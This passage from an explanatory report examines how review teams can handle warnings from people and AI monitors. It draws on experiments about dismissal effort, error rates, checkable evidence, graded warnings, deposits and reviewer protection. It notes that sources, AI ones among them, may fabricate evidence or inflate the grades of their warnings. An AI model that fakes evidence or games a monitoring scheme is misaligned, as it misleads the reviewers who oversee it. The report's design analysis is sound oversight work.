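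Those participants accepted more of the wrong figures but rejected fewer of the right ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 68 percent with the extra step and 66 percent without it, and the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work mainly shifted the criterion, which is how much evidence people needed before they disagreed. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, although the bonus was only £0.75.

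Although the figures were not warnings, the result suggests that reviewers would probably accept more false warnings if dismissing one required a written explanation and accepting it took one click. In drug-alert software, by contrast, dismissing a warning is usually easier than accepting it.

If dismissing a warning takes more work than accepting it, a team can easily correct the imbalance by asking for the same short reason for either decision. If the team instead makes dismissal much easier than acceptance, it will dismiss true warnings. The first it dismisses may be those from honest sources with little evidence, since they take the most work to follow up.

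### Telling reviewers how often a source is wrong

Reviewers may not quickly learn on their own how reliable a source is. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, but this didn't meaningfully change how participants treated the next seven. A team could tell reviewers the audited error rate for each source and, if there are enough cases, for each kind of warning. Publishing error rates might also protect reviewers, since mock jurors were more forgiving when they knew how often an AI's all-clears were wrong.

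People don't always make good use of such information. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports that participants gave an AI fact-checker's assessments too little weight even after being told its probabilities were accurate, mainly because they were too confident in their own information.

The audit takes the most resources. Publishing a source's error rate can also lead reviewers to dismiss true warnings from a source that has sent only a few. If a source's first three warnings prove false, its long-run share of true warnings could still plausibly be as high as 63 percent. A source that looks for rare but terrible problems will have a poor record even if it does its job well. Other sources may protect their records by withholding reasonable suspicions they can't prove. A team can reduce these effects by publishing the number of audited cases next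 to each rate and by telling reviewers how serious the true warnings were.

### Judging before seeing the flag

A reviewer who judges an item before seeing whether the AI flagged it cannot copy the flag. But if reviewers receive only flagged items, they know the AI flagged each one, so the team would have to mix in unflagged items. In the 10,000-item example, adding one unflagged item for each flag would double the work to 1,086 items, and the added items would contain on average only 0.3 of the five problems that the monitor missed.

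The unaided work has some value as practice. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of these procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so loss of skill may not be the only cause of the drop. Judging first may also give reviewers some legal protection, as it did in one of the mock-juror experiments.

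Judging first does not prevent reviewers from counting the same evidence twice, as the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did. Reviewers who have already recorded an item as harmless may be reluctant to change their minds, and could therefore dismiss true warnings about subtle problems. Independent judgements also produce more disagreements for someone to settle. In a breast-screening trial cited by Sossavi and colleagues, replacing one of two radiologists with AI increased these disagreements by 38 percent.

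### Asking for evidence that reviewers can check

Evidence that is easy to check can help reviewers tell true warnings from false ones, whereas many other remedies only make them more or less cautious. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, AI reviewers given labelled evidence rejected much less correct work while still catching nearly every error. In the code-audit experiment, it also helped to have a model verify each claim separately before giving a verdict.

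A warning needs evidence as well as an explanation, because a source can write a fluent explanation of a danger that does not exist. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes methods that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves from those that explain an AI system or indicate how certain it is. A source can also fabricate evidence, as happened when curl was sent invented debugging output, so the best evidence is something the reviewer can reproduce, such as a short program that triggers the reported crash.

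This remedy adds little work when the source already has the evidence, but it can silence honest people who don't. A nurse may notice that a patient looks unwell before any measurement changes. A junior employee may suspect fraud without having access to the accounts. If a team rejects every unproven warning, it won't learn how many were true.

The team could read the warnings with the most evidence first, and still investigate a random sample of those with little evidence. If 4 of 200 sampled warnings prove true, that is 2 percent, about the rate at which acting on a warning becomes worthwhile when a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The team would then have little reason to discard the other poorly supported warnings unread.

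### Graded warnings and graded answers

A graded warning tells reviewers how likely a problem is, so they don't have to treat every flag alike. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 1,501 people judged whether statements were true after seeing an AI's estimated probability for each, and they were right 73.5 percent of the time. The researchers predicted that accuracy would be 73.2 percent with only three levels of probability and 67.3 percent with no AI assessment. A second experiment supported both predictions, so a simple scale may be nearly as useful as exact probabilities. However, the three levels were numbers, and a label such as "red" might work less well.

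A high grade can also discourage checking. Participants spent about 40 percent less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated as 50 percent likely to be true. A false warning marked "near-certain" might therefore receive the least scrutiny.

Sources that gain when their warnings are accepted have a reason to give every warning the top grade. Reviewers might then never reach true warnings from an honest source that admits to being unsure. The team can limit this by basing grades on its own audits and reading a random sample of low-grade warnings.

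Reviewers can also give a probability instead of a yes or no, as some people in the blood-cell experiment did. Epping and colleagues used the images with known answers to correct each person's probabilities, then averaged nine people's answers and corrected the average. When 20 percent of the feedback images showed cancer, the final labels missed about 9 percent of the cancerous cells, while labels based on yes-or-no votes missed 28 percent. The probability-based labels raised false alarms on about 3 percent of the healthy cells.

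The second correction mattered because the group shared a bias. Before that correction, about three quarters of the images that the group rated roughly 29 to 43 percent likely to be cancerous were cancerous, so its estimates for these images were too low. A team that accepts too many warnings could use the same method to lower its estimates, provided it keeps testing them against known cases.

Voting does not remove a bias that all the reviewers share. If three reviewers as cautious as Team A voted independently on each warning, the majority would accept 65 percent of the false warnings, compared with 60 percent for a single reviewer.

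### Limits and deposits for senders

A team can limit how many warnings each source sends, or charge a deposit that it refunds if the warning proves sound. In the earlier example of a $1,000 bug bounty, an invented report earned its sender $5 on average. If the company kept a $10 deposit for each report it rejected, the sender would instead lose about $5 on average. Someone whose reports were right 15 percent of the time would still gain about $140 per report.

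A volunteer who receives no bounty would lose $8.50 per report on average at the same success rate. The team could reduce this loss by returning the deposit for any report that identifies a real defect, even a harmless one. But some people can't afford a deposit or don't want to reveal who they are to pay one. No published trial seems to have tested deposits for vulnerability reports, so it is unclear how many honest reporters they would drive away.

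Limits are simpler, but they can block honest sources, as Apple's did with Bynario. A limit on an AI monitor could hide an emergency, because many true warnings may arrive together when a new version of a system starts to fail. A review team would be safer using the limit to decide which warnings to read first, while keeping the rest and alerting someone when the queue grows unusually fast.

### Protecting reviewers who dismiss warnings

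Reviewers who could lose their jobs for missing a problem have a reason to accept warnings that their organisation would want them to dismiss. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". They list enough time and clear responsibilities among the conditions for effective oversight.

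An organisation could promise not to punish a reviewer for a miss if the reviewer recorded a reason that made sense on the evidence available at the time. The juror experiments suggest that the procedure a reviewer follows affects how much blame they receive, but no published study appears to have tested whether such a promise changes reviewers' decisions. An employer's promise also can't bind a court, so a doctor who fears a lawsuit may remain just as cautious.

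Protecting reviewers could lead to more misses if they learn which excuses are always accepted. Doctors who override drug alerts often choose the same standard reason, and a reviewer could similarly write "insufficient evidence" on every warning from a source that can offer little evidence. To prevent this, someone has to investigate a sample of the dismissed warnings as well as read the reasons. The organisation should also tell reviewers when they accepted a false warning, because otherwise they will hear only about their misses.
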